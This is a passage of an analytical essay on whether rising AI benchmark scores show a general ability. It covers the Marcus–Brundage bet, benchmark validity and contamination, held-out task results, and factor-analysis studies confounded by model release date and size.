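| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Expert | Undecided; length is no longer the obstacle, but "bug-free" is very hard to confirm |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Best in the world | Unmet in Marcus's view; a matter of taste |
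| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Best in the world | Undecided; also a matter of taste |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Best in the world | Arguable after Navier–Stokes, but people contributed to that result and the terms allow them little or no part |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Best in the world | Probably within reach; the agreed test is 20 papers out of 20 |

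The last row of Marcus's count is out of date, and may never have been right. He published the count about a week before the Navier–Stokes news. A model that can produce a computer-checked version of a 166-page proof at the frontier of mathematics should be able to handle papers that rely only on theorems already in the standard libraries, which is all the terms now require.

Brundage may still lose. AI can fail only two of the tasks, and three of them call for a book, a screenplay and a discovery at the level of the world's top prizes. Even if AI does everything else, it has to manage one of those. In January 2025, forecasters on the public site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The site's forecasters also gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and 90% that it would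 convert arbitrary proofs. They expected AI to do most of the individual tasks, but thought it unlikely to do eight by 2027. If Marcus wins, it may be because of the three prize-level tasks, which require work that most competent people will never produce either.

A mid-2026 review of another set of predictions, *Hurtling through 2026*, also mixes problems that have an answer key with work that depends on taste. One easy item, which a marker can check, was to solve the hardest problem at that year's IMO, after every model had failed the hardest one in 2025. One hard item was to make a text adventure from a one-paragraph prompt, with ten hours of play as good as a well-loved existing game, or an original visual novel clearly better than another favourite. The forecaster consulted two AI models, and both gave the answer that nobody had done this yet. It isn't obvious how anyone could check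 that without playing the games for ten hours and debating their quality.

### How much a fallen problem proves

The challenge is to name a problem that somebody can describe in a sentence and check later. That requirement lets people be held to their answers, but it also selects the problems that developers can most easily train for. Once Marcus has named a task, a company can collect examples of it, build a grader and train a model on it. Yudkowsky noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room when he asked his question, so the panellists knew that if they named anything too easy, Hassabis could have his company do it. The challenge leaves out difficulties that nobody can state clearly, which include much of what makes open-ended work hard.

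For the same reason, a sceptic's failure to name an obstacle is weak evidence that none exists. Mateusz, the listener who compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole, took the comparison from debates about AI safety. There, a pessimist keeps naming dangers and an optimist keeps suggesting remedies, until the pessimist points out that a danger nobody has thought of will eventually get through. Mateusz expected the same of obstacles to AI progress.

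In his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski replied that capability researchers get "infinite retries", whereas in safety the first problem people fail to catch could kill them. He added that people don't have to solve every capability problem themselves, because if AI gets good enough at AI research, it can take over that work even while it still has basic limitations in other areas.

The point about retries gives a reason to expect that known failures will eventually be fixed, but little idea of when. There may also be fewer separate problems than Mateusz supposed. Benson-Tilsen's main worry is a single large gap, the ability to arrive at concepts independently instead of copying them, and researchers could fix many of its symptoms without fixing the cause. Demski's second reply requires only some skills to keep improving, but they must include the ones that AI research depends on.

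How much, then, should a run of fallen problems change someone's mind? It depends on how likely the run would have been under each explanation. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that sceptics name ten problems, that each falls or survives independently of the others, and that the chance of a fall depends on what is going on inside AI development:

| Explanation | Chance that one named problem falls | Chance that all ten fall |
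|---|---|---|
| One general ability is growing | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Developers train skills one by one | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Progress has stalled | 0.3 | 0.000006 |

The last column is the middle one raised to the tenth power. Dividing one row's value in that column by another's shows how strongly ten falls favour the first explanation over the second. They favour a growing general ability over stalled progress by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, but over skill-by-skill training by only about 3 to 1. Someone who began with even odds between those last two would end up only about 76% confident in a general ability. Reaching 100 to 1 between them would take 40 falls in a row.

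Problems that AI has not solved are also evidence, though people who enjoy the challenge seldom count them. With these numbers, a problem is twice as likely to remain unsolved if AI improves through skill-by-skill training (0.2) as it is if AI has a growing general ability (0.1). One unsolved problem therefore offsets the evidence from about six solved ones.

Treating the ten problems as independent favors the optimist. MATH, the IMO and the conversion of proofs are all mathematics, so one improvement in training could solve all three. If the ten problems amounted to three separate trials, the odds against stalled progress would be 27 to 1 instead of 59,000 to 1, and the odds against skill-by-skill training would fall to about 1.4 to 1.

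The invented numbers could be too high or too low, but the lopsided result does not depend on their exact values. The evidence has repeatedly contradicted the view that AI has stalled. But even if AI solved ten of the named problems, that would hardly test the view that developers add skills separately.

### A fairer challenge

A better challenge would use problems for which the remaining explanations make different predictions. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that AI has a 0.7 chance of solving a task nobody could prepare for if a general ability is growing, and a 0.2 chance if developers train skills one by one. Solving two such tasks would favour general ability by about 12 to 1, which is stronger evidence than ten famous problems provided in the example above.

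A neutral third party should choose such tasks. It could draw them from work that people were already paying for, keep them secret, and give each one to the models once. Beforehand, the two sides would write down their probabilities and what they would conclude from each result, as Marcus and Brundage partly did. They would also agree on the budget and test setup, so that nobody could later blame a failure on a cheap model or credit a success to a large team of engineers. Barnett's experience suggests that someone without a stake should also check first whether the tasks are as hard as they sound. This approach would be expensive because each secret task can be used only once, after which developers can train on it.

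Open-ended work has no answer key to keep secret. The person who needed the work could judge it by whether they used it and how much they had to fix, ideally without knowing whether a colleague or a model had done it. Nobody would have to define success in advance, but users can be fooled. A legal brief that cites an invented case may satisfy the lawyer who asked for it until the other side looks the case up, so the judges would have to reassess the work some months later.

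## The case that benchmark scores say little about broad competence

Sceptics accept that benchmark scores have risen but doubt that the rise reveals much about how well models do work in general. Their reasons are independent, so an optimist could accept any one of them and still reject the others. A benchmark may not measure the ability it is named after. Scores can rise because models have already seen the questions, or because developers have trained for the test. Tests cover only some kinds of work. And when a model passes a test that seemed to require general intelligence, the test may never have required it.

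### What the tests measure

Bean and colleagues studied how the makers of benchmarks justify them. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with a small language model. A team of 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered the same questions about each.

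Most of the papers (78%) defined the ability they set out to test, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions open to dispute. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the test measured that ability. Just 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others had little way of knowing whether a two-point lead was due to chance.

These figures describe what the makers wrote, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody has argued for it. Where two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also mostly missed tests that companies release without peer review. When Bean and colleagues applied their own checklist to GSM8K, they found it a generally valid test of school mathematics, although contamination had probably helped to raise scores over time and its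 makers had not analysed the models' errors. They also wanted more clarity where people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. This concern is narrow, but it applies to the step the optimist wager needs, from a specific skill to a broader one.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped by the ability or behaviour each was meant to test. If these groupings are meaningful, two reasoning tests should rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. But the rankings agreed about equally well in both cases.

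They then tried to predict each model's answer to each question, using either one ability level for both benchmarks in a pair or a separate level for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate levels improved the predictions by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. Benchmarks meant to measure different abilities were therefore no easier to tell apart than benchmarks meant to measure the same one.

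Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared answer format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* reports that, in a study of 11 models, just reordering the options in a multiple-choice test could change the scores.

Desai and colleagues also found tests whose labels are misleading about what they measure. In BBQ, a test of social bias, one item tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may reason badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests.

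If tests of reasoning and knowledge rank models in the same order, they may all measure one broad ability, whatever their titles. That would support the view that benchmark scores predict broad competence, but Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate any such ability. The effect of format is harder to reconcile with that view, because few jobs consist of multiple-choice questions.

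Kearns offers the optimist a statistical reply. Any one mathematics benchmark may be flawed, but there are many of them, and their errors should tend to cancel out. How well this works depends on whether the errors are independent. If each test's error has variance *σ*², and the errors of any two tests have a correlation of *r*, then the average of *n* tests has an error variance of

*σ*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

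Averaging a hundred tests reduces the error variance to 1% of a single test's if the correlation *r* between their errors is 0, but if *r* is 0.3, the variance never falls below 30%, however many tests are averaged. Tests have correlated errors when they share a format or when a developer prepares for all the popular ones at once.

Flawed benchmarks can still help researchers find widely useful methods. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and the result started the boom in deep learning. The winning method proved useful for many other tasks, but the program that won could only label photographs.

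### How a score rises without the ability

The simplest way is contamination, when test questions leak into the training data. Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of the questions unaided and has memorised a share *m* of them. If the memorised questions are of average difficulty, its score is

*s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*

A model that has memorised the answers to 30% of a benchmark's questions and can solve half of the rest will score 65%. A successor that is no more able but has memorised 60% will score 80%. A chart of the two scores would look like progress, although both models would get 50% on new questions of the same kind.

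A model can have an advantage on a benchmark without having seen the exact questions. James Fodor points out in a 2025 critique of benchmarks that a model can learn the form of a problem from similar examples, so changing the numbers in a question won't fully remove this advantage.

Bean and colleagues describe how scores can become inflated without any leak of test questions. Developers try many training methods and keep those that raise the score on a popular test, so over time they favour methods that happen to suit it. Chance alone can also inflate the score. If a company tries 20 equally good methods, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 3.7 points too high.

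Developers can also train directly for a test by writing or buying thousands of practice tasks like the ones in it. Fodor compares this to coaching for an IQ test, which raises a person's score but makes it a worse guide to how they do on other tasks. Such practice can teach real skills. A model trained on thousands of tax returns may learn to fill them in correctly, but its success with tax returns is then poor evidence that it can do other tasks well.

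A comparison by Mercor, a company that sells tests and training data to AI developers, suggests how large the combined effect might be. GDPval is a public benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor wrote an extension to it, held the new tasks back from publication, and listed each model's score on both sets:

| Model | Public tasks | Held-back tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
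| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

The drops alone are weak evidence, because the new tasks may be harder. Their unequal sizes are stronger evidence. Of the five models, Fable 5 scored lowest on the public tasks, by about six points, and highest on the held-back tasks. Extra difficulty alone would not easily explain that, but it could have happened if the other four models were better prepared for the public tasks. However, differences in grading could also have contributed, and the other four models stayed in roughly the same order. Mercor also sells private tests, so it has a commercial reason to show that public ones are unreliable.

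The optimist's best answer is in the same table, where all five models scored between 57% and 66% on unpublished tasks. Contamination and practice may have inflated the public scores, but they can't account for most of the models' performance.

### Which work gets a test

In *A benchmark map of the US economy* (October 2026), Mercor also tried to measure how much of the economy benchmarks cover. The company started with the US Department of Labor's list of 923 occupations and the 18,797 tasks that make them up. A lawyer's tasks, for example, include drafting contracts, presenting evidence in court and supervising assistants. Mercor then chose 29 benchmarks and had a language model match each test item to the tasks it resembled. Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five items matched it.

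Only 924 tasks, about 5%, met that standard, and 208 occupations had at least one of them. Using estimates of how people divide their time, Mercor concluded that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. In computing and mathematics, 29 of 36 occupations had at least one covered task, compared with 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. The benchmarks covered much of what AI might do for lawyers but hardly anything that legal secretaries or court clerks do.

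Mercor could profit from every gap on this map. In November 2026 its chief executive announced $750 million in new funding and predicted that every job would need its own AI agents, which Mercor would help companies test and train (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). The company acknowledges that its choices lower the coverage figure. It used a short, provisional list, limited the number of benchmarks from any one field, and excluded saturated benchmarks and tests that only ask questions. The true coverage is therefore higher, by an unknown amount. *AI Agents for Human Work*, an academic project, found a similar imbalance, with agent benchmarks concentrated on programming while 92.4% of employment is in other fields.

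Sceptics usually add that people write tests for whatever is easy to state and grade. The review by Bean and colleagues offers some support for this, since 81% of the benchmarks it covered graded at least some answers by checking for an exact match. That method works only when the grader knows the right answer in advance, which rules out a great deal of ordinary work. Mercor's map doesn't show the same preference for easy tasks. In it, a task was more likely to be covered if its occupation had a larger total wage bill, which suggests that test makers also consider how much money is at stake.

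However, the lack of tests for work such as a court clerk's leaves little evidence either way about whether models can do it. When someone does write a test, models may do very well. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, a study for Mercor, gave simplified accounting tasks to 12 junior accountants, who scored about 37% on average. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right, each in under ten minutes. These were well-specified problems, and Barton notes that AI seems to have added little, if anything, to US productivity growth. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that models score highly only on academic exams.

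Optimists can also argue that a good test samples skills rather than jobs, just as a driving test uses only a few roads. According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, the benchmarks in one comparison together covered 56.5% of work activities but 85.4% of 41 skill categories. If skills carry over from one job to another, the second figure matters more. But a driving test works because people who can drive on a few roads can nearly always drive on others, and sceptics doubt that models' skills carry over as reliably.

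### Human tests and machine test-takers

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that much of the problem with benchmarks comes from giving machines tests designed for people. She made this argument in *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (2026) and made similar points in a lecture, written up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. A model may answer a question by memorising the material, by drawing on many similar questions, or by using an accidental pattern in the test that people would never notice.

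Her warning example is Clever Hans, a German horse who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. An official board studied him in 1904 and concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then changed the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw a slight change in the person's expression, which more sums asked in the usual way would not have revealed.

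Mitchell recommends the same approach for AI. Her group gave three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles in which the solver sees how some coloured grids change and must change a new grid in the same way. The researchers also asked for the rule in words. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time. The models did so only about 70% of the time, and otherwise gave a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples by accident. A score based on the grids alone would have overstated how often the models found the intended rule. The comparison is imperfect, since a model's description of its rule may not match what it did to produce the grid.

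Small changes to a question can also show that a model relies on a shortcut. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell describes an arithmetic problem about a boy picking kiwis, to which researchers at Apple added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse on questions with such additions.

Fodor relies heavily on results like these. He argues that benchmarks are poor evidence of general reasoning, and that tests with altered questions had already shown that models lacked it. He also cites GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Human experts did four times as well as non-experts on its hardest questions and twice as well on the easier ones, while language models scored about the same on both. Fodor takes this as a sign that the models were not solving the problems as an expert would, and may have relied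 on superficial cues. He seems right that they were not working as an expert would, but it doesn't follow that they relied on superficial cues, because a model with very wide knowledge might also find obscure questions no harder than common ones.

Part of this case is out of date. Fodor's evidence comes from models such as GPT-4 and o1-preview, and a weakness in those models is a poor guide to models two years newer. He also objected that FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, requires only a final number, so a model might reach it by clever guessing without understanding the mathematics. That worry was reasonable in 2025, but it no longer justifies a general doubt about models' mathematics. A model has since helped to produce a 166-page proof of the Navier–Stokes result, which a computer has checked line by line and which could not have been produced by guessing.

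New AI successes weaken Mitchell's position less, because it concerns how to find out what a model can do and doesn't depend on the model failing. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she discussed recent AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics and still held that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. Some researchers who want to measure progress towards general intelligence partly agree. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing separate mental abilities drawn from psychology and neuroscience, but accepts that some of these may not matter for machines, and that machines probably have others that people lack.

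### The missing update

When a model does something impressive, people rightly conclude that it is more capable than they thought. Benson-Tilsen, who debated Demski about timelines, argues that they tend not to also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they thought. He calls this a "missing update".

If a model passes a test thought to require general intelligence, either the model is generally intelligent or the test didn't require it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks a model has a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, in which case it is certain to pass. They are also 80% sure that only a generally intelligent model could pass. If they are wrong about that, a narrower model has a 50% chance of passing. The probability of a pass is then 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.19. If the model passes, the chance that it is generally intelligent rises from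 10% to 53% (0.1 ÷ 0.19), while the chance that the test required general intelligence falls from 80% to 42% (0.08 ÷ 0.19).

Now suppose the model fails an unfamiliar task that a generally intelligent model would fail 10% of the time and a narrower model 70% of the time. The chance that the model is generally intelligent drops back to 14%, and the chance that the test required general intelligence drops to 11%. From the two results, the person has learned a lot about the test but very little about the model.

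The calculation also limits how far a sceptic can take this argument. Before the failure, the pass had made general intelligence five times as likely, even with the second update included. A sceptic who attributes every success to an easy test leaves out the first update. As models pass tests that have less in common, it also becomes harder to believe that each test had its own shortcut.

Benson-Tilsen explains why such shortcuts might be common. When a person talks fluently about category theory, we can safely assume they can recognise its structures in a new setting. He thinks this inference fails for language models, because developers have optimised them for tasks that are short, are easy to score and have many examples. The best signs of deeper understanding tend to take a long time and have no clear score, so they influence training less and get less attention from people who are impressed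 by the results.

In the debate, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also asked what justifies the step from "AI is doing more and more tasks" to "AI will soon do truly novel ones", and ruled out "obviously" as an answer. He suspected that people were relying on an unstated premise, perhaps that success has already been spreading to more creative tasks and will continue to, that models don't need to be creative as long as they help human researchers build ones that are, or that models are already fully creative. Evidence for one of these premises would do little to support the others. For example, if models speed up AI research, that supports the second premise but doesn't show that they are creative.

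The first premise is closest to the optimist wager. Its reliability depends on how closely the tasks AI has mastered resemble the ones still to come. In 2025 Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed that models did poorly on novel and creative tasks. Many of those tasks were also hard to grade, so it was difficult to tell whether novelty or the difficulty of grading was the cause. The Navier–Stokes proof separates the two, because nobody knew the answer beforehand but a computer could check it. Sceptics can therefore no longer treat novelty itself as the barrier, at least in mathematics, though they can still argue that progress depends on having answers that can be checked.

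Optimists accuse sceptics of changing what "creative" means. The word once seemed to cover new proofs, but it no longer seems to now that AI helps to produce them. Benson-Tilsen has no patience with the people he has met who deny any difference between novel and ordinary tasks. Demski accepts that there is a difference. But if nobody can say in advance what would count as creative, the word doesn't help anyone make a forecast.

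Benson-Tilsen's definition is more precise than the word "creative". It depends on whether a mind arrived at an idea itself or copied it, and the idea doesn't have to be new to the world. In his view, children work out what a chair is largely by themselves and only later attach the word to it. By this standard, even a famous proof might not count if the model built it entirely from concepts that people already supplied. An optimist can reasonably object that a sceptic could say this about any achievement after the fact.

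The definition does, however, suggest a test that could prove him wrong. Because the idea need not be new, researchers could remove every trace of a known concept from a model's training data, then give the model problems where the concept would help and see whether the model comes up with it. They would have to remove closely related concepts too, or a success would prove nothing. They would also need to train a large model from scratch, since a small one might fail just because of its size.

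## One general ability, or many skills trained together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. Epoch AI compared model rankings on 15 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

The optimist wager predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if developers trained many separate skills at the same time, so the pattern can't show by itself which view is right. Researchers have tried to measure how strong the pattern is, and how much of it remains after accounting for newer and larger models being better at nearly everything.

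### How much one dimension accounts for

Most of these researchers use one of two related methods. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Factor analysis, which psychologists use to find the general factor in people, is meant to explain only the variation that tests share, leaving out any that is specific to one test. The two methods often give similar percentages, but these are not strictly comparable.

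If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component of *k* tests accounts for this share of the variance:

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.7, the first principal component will account for 73% of the variance, whatever the reason for the correlations. A large first component is therefore just another way of describing high correlations, not separate evidence of a general ability.

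In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues studied 29 models, many of them versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They described the results with three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together these accounted for 82% of the variance. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, but reasoning and language modelling at only 0.22. The three-factor description fitted the data rather poorly, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small number of models.

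The data from Burnell and colleagues contain a single dominant dimension, although their result sounds like evidence against one. The average correlation across the 27 tasks is 0.56, so the first component must account for at least 58% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, a standard step that makes factors easier to interpret and spreads the variance among them. The number of abilities a study reports depends partly on choices like this.

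Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. In March 2024 they collected results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The average correlation between 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics was 0.73, according to Zhu's summary in *One Capability or Many?* (2026). Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor, plus a smaller one for specialist knowledge and reading. They left open whether the models were showing intelligence, which they link to solving new problems, or achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training.

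Later studies reached similar results with newer models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component accounted for 90%, but used only 19 models and five benchmarks.

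Greg Burnham reported a lower figure in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, where the first component explained about half the variance across benchmarks created since 2023. This may be because he included tests of game playing and computer use as well as science and mathematics. Many models had not taken every test, so Burnham estimated the missing scores from those of similar models, which probably made the scores look more alike than they were.

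| Study | Models | Tests | Largest dimension | Other dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% after rotation | Two, at 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66%, by Krakauer's account | One, for knowledge and reading |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | None |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | None distinguishable from chance |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Created since 2023 | About 50% | One, borderline |

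In most of these studies, a single common dimension explained more of the variation in models' scores than the 40 to 50% typical of people. But psychologists usually compare people of similar ages who took the same tests at about the same time. Several of these studies compare models released years apart, and most compare models of very different sizes.

### How release date inflates a correlation

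Take six invented models, three from 2024 and three from 2026:

| Model | Year | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2024 | 20 | 30 |
| Q | 2024 | 25 | 25 |
| R | 2024 | 30 | 20 |
| S | 2026 | 70 | 80 |
| T | 2026 | 75 | 75 |
| U | 2026 | 80 | 70 |

Across all six models, the correlation between the tests is 0.95. Within each year it is −1, so models that do better on test A do worse on test B.

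The average score on each test is 50. Multiplying each model's distance from 50 on test A by its distance from 50 on test B, and adding up the six products, gives 3,650. The squared distances add up to 3,850 on each test, so the correlation is 3,650 divided by 3,850, or 0.95. It is this high because the gap between the years adds 3,750 to the first total, while the differences within years subtract only 100.

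In a component analysis of these scores, one dimension would account for 97% of the variance. That dimension reflects a real improvement, since the 2026 models are much better at both tests. But it wouldn't help a buyer choose among the 2026 models, because the best model on one test is the worst on the other.

The correlation depends on the size of the gap. If the 2026 models had been only 20 points better on average, the correlation would have been 0.71, and with a ten-point gap it would have been 0.2. Faster progress can therefore make a general factor look stronger even if the relation between the skills stays the same.

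Something similar happens with real benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that the models with measured time horizons range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, another benchmark in the same comparison, has scores only for models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other tests.

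Model size can have the same effect. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared models' scores on MATH and on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Across 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, the correlation was about +0.5. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, it was −0.64. The paper attributes the change of sign largely to the different mix of model sizes. Size can't be the whole explanation, because controlling for it barely changed the correlation in the subset. How people chose or trained those 188 models probably mattered too.

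### What remains after the correction

Researchers can correct for release date by estimating the typical score for each date and analysing only how far each model falls above or below it. When Krakauer did this for his 19 models, release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. After the correction, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The remaining differences were still positively correlated for all ten pairs of benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.71.

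He also compared models within shorter periods. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. Krakauer concludes that models became less alike as companies began to specialise, which is the "fall" in his title. Seven models per period are too few to establish this. Small samples produce large first components by chance: when he shuffled the scores to destroy any link between the tests, the first component still reached about 58% in one shuffle out of 20. Adding or dropping one unusual model could also easily move the figure by several points.

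Krakauer's evidence of trade-offs between skills is weaker still. After removing the first component, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He took this to mean that models gain in one area, such as knowledge, partly at the expense of another, such as coding. But removing the first component tends to produce negative correlations anyway. When five tests have equal weight in that component, as they nearly did here, each model's leftover scores must add up to zero. If those scores vary across models by the same amount on each test, their correlations will average −1/4, whether or not the models trade one skill for another.

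Zhu's study is better designed because he fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data. In July 2026 he copied the scores from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. His main analysis used the 96 entries with scores on all 12 benchmarks, some of which were the same model at different reasoning settings. The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance the tests shared. Release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor, and when he corrected for date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%.

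He had predicted a drop of at least 15 percentage points, so he reported the 14.9-point drop as a miss. That narrow miss matters less than the uncertainty, which ranged from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop. When he counted each model only once, the drop was 24 points. The share also depends on his use of three factors, although the standard comparison with random data supported only one. The common factor is closely related to release date, but these data aren't enough to determine precisely how much of it would disappear without the trend.

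Zhu then tested how well a single number predicts scores on four of his benchmarks, which imitate paid work or tasks that require software tools. He hid the scores on each of these in turn and predicted them from the other 11 tests. Release date and model scale alone accounted for 46% of the variance in the hidden scores. A simple average of the other tests raised this to 77%, and a profile of three factors raised it to 81%. The average did slightly better than the profile when he used a different family of prediction methods, but those methods were less accurate overall.

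The 77% figure strongly supports the first of the optimist's three claims, that models scoring higher on one benchmark score higher on others. It is weaker support for predictions about untested work, because Zhu predicted each of the four work benchmarks from 11 others that included the three similar ones.

In the larger set from which Ilić and Gignac drew their 591 models, half had submission dates within a span of about 99 days. Some were modified versions of older models, but age differences alone are unlikely to explain an average correlation of 0.73. Model size is a more serious rival explanation. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the effect of size from scores on a different set of tasks, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

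These corrections for date and size can remove too much. Newer and larger models really are better, so the corrections also remove real progress. They help a buyer choosing between models of the same age, but researchers who want to explain why models improve still have to account for what the corrections remove, including why so many scores rise from one year to the next.

### The largest study and the most sceptical one

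*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used results from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Most earlier studies analysed one total score per benchmark, but this one used models' answers to individual questions, so it could check whether questions in the same benchmark belonged together. It compared six possible structures, including one general ability, six unrelated abilities (one per benchmark), and a general ability combined with a smaller, separate ability for each benchmark.

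The researchers preferred a structure that combined a general ability with abilities specific to individual benchmarks. It scored 0.95 at predicting withheld answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 for a general ability alone. A structure with six unrelated abilities also scored 0.95 but failed to account for the correlations between benchmarks. The general ability rose strongly and consistently with model size, as did the ability specific to MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. The abilities specific to two difficult reasoning tests hardly changed with size once the researchers accounted for the general ability.

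Many of the 4,000 entries are modified or merged copies of a few base models, so they are not independent cases. Hardy and colleagues controlled for who had submitted each model, which helps but doesn't make the sample more varied. The leaderboard also covers only downloadable models and six benchmarks, so it can't show how the strongest commercial models differ. Still, the results are good evidence that a general factor exists among open models and reflects their size, but doesn't capture some real differences between skills.

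Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical. In *On the Measure of a Model*, they argue that scores on supposed intelligence tests are only weakly related to how well models do in practice. As evidence, they present two charts and report no correlation in either. The first compares models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The second shows results on question answering, extracting names from text, and programming.

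A few mismatched rankings are weak evidence against a general factor, and they can't outweigh studies that compared many more models on many more tests. People may vote for an answer because they like its tone or length, so a model can be good at puzzles without winning votes. The charts do show that scores on one test with an ambitious name may be a poor guide to scores on another, but this can happen even when the average correlation between tests is strong.

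Their conceptual argument is better. They point out that broad performance can arise because tasks have overlapping demands, even if no single ability produces all of it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar argument in 1916 against Charles Spearman, who had proposed the general factor in 1904. If there are thousands of small, independent skills and each test draws on a random 70% of them, any two tests will share many skills, and their scores will correlate at about 0.7. A factor analysis would then find a dominant general factor, even though none of the underlying skills is general.

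### Deep and contingent worlds

Burnham describes two possible explanations for the correlations in models. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Raising that ability is all a developer can do, and it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and improving each takes completely different work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

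Both worlds can produce exactly the same table of scores. Suppose that a model's score on each test is

*x* = *c* + *e*

where *c* is the same for all of a model's tests and *e* is particular to one test. If *c* has a variance of 3 across models and *e* has a variance of 1, any two tests will correlate at 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. In the deep world, *c* is the model's general ability. In the contingent world, it is the amount of effort its developer has put into every skill. No analysis of the scores can reveal which it is, because the formula is the same.

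Correcting for release date doesn't settle the question, because companies that release models in the same month have different amounts of money, staff and computing power. A rich company can train its model harder on law, coding and mathematics than a poor one can, and the model will then do better at all three, even if training in one never helps with another. The correlations that Krakauer and Zhu found after their corrections are therefore consistent with either one general ability or many skills trained together.

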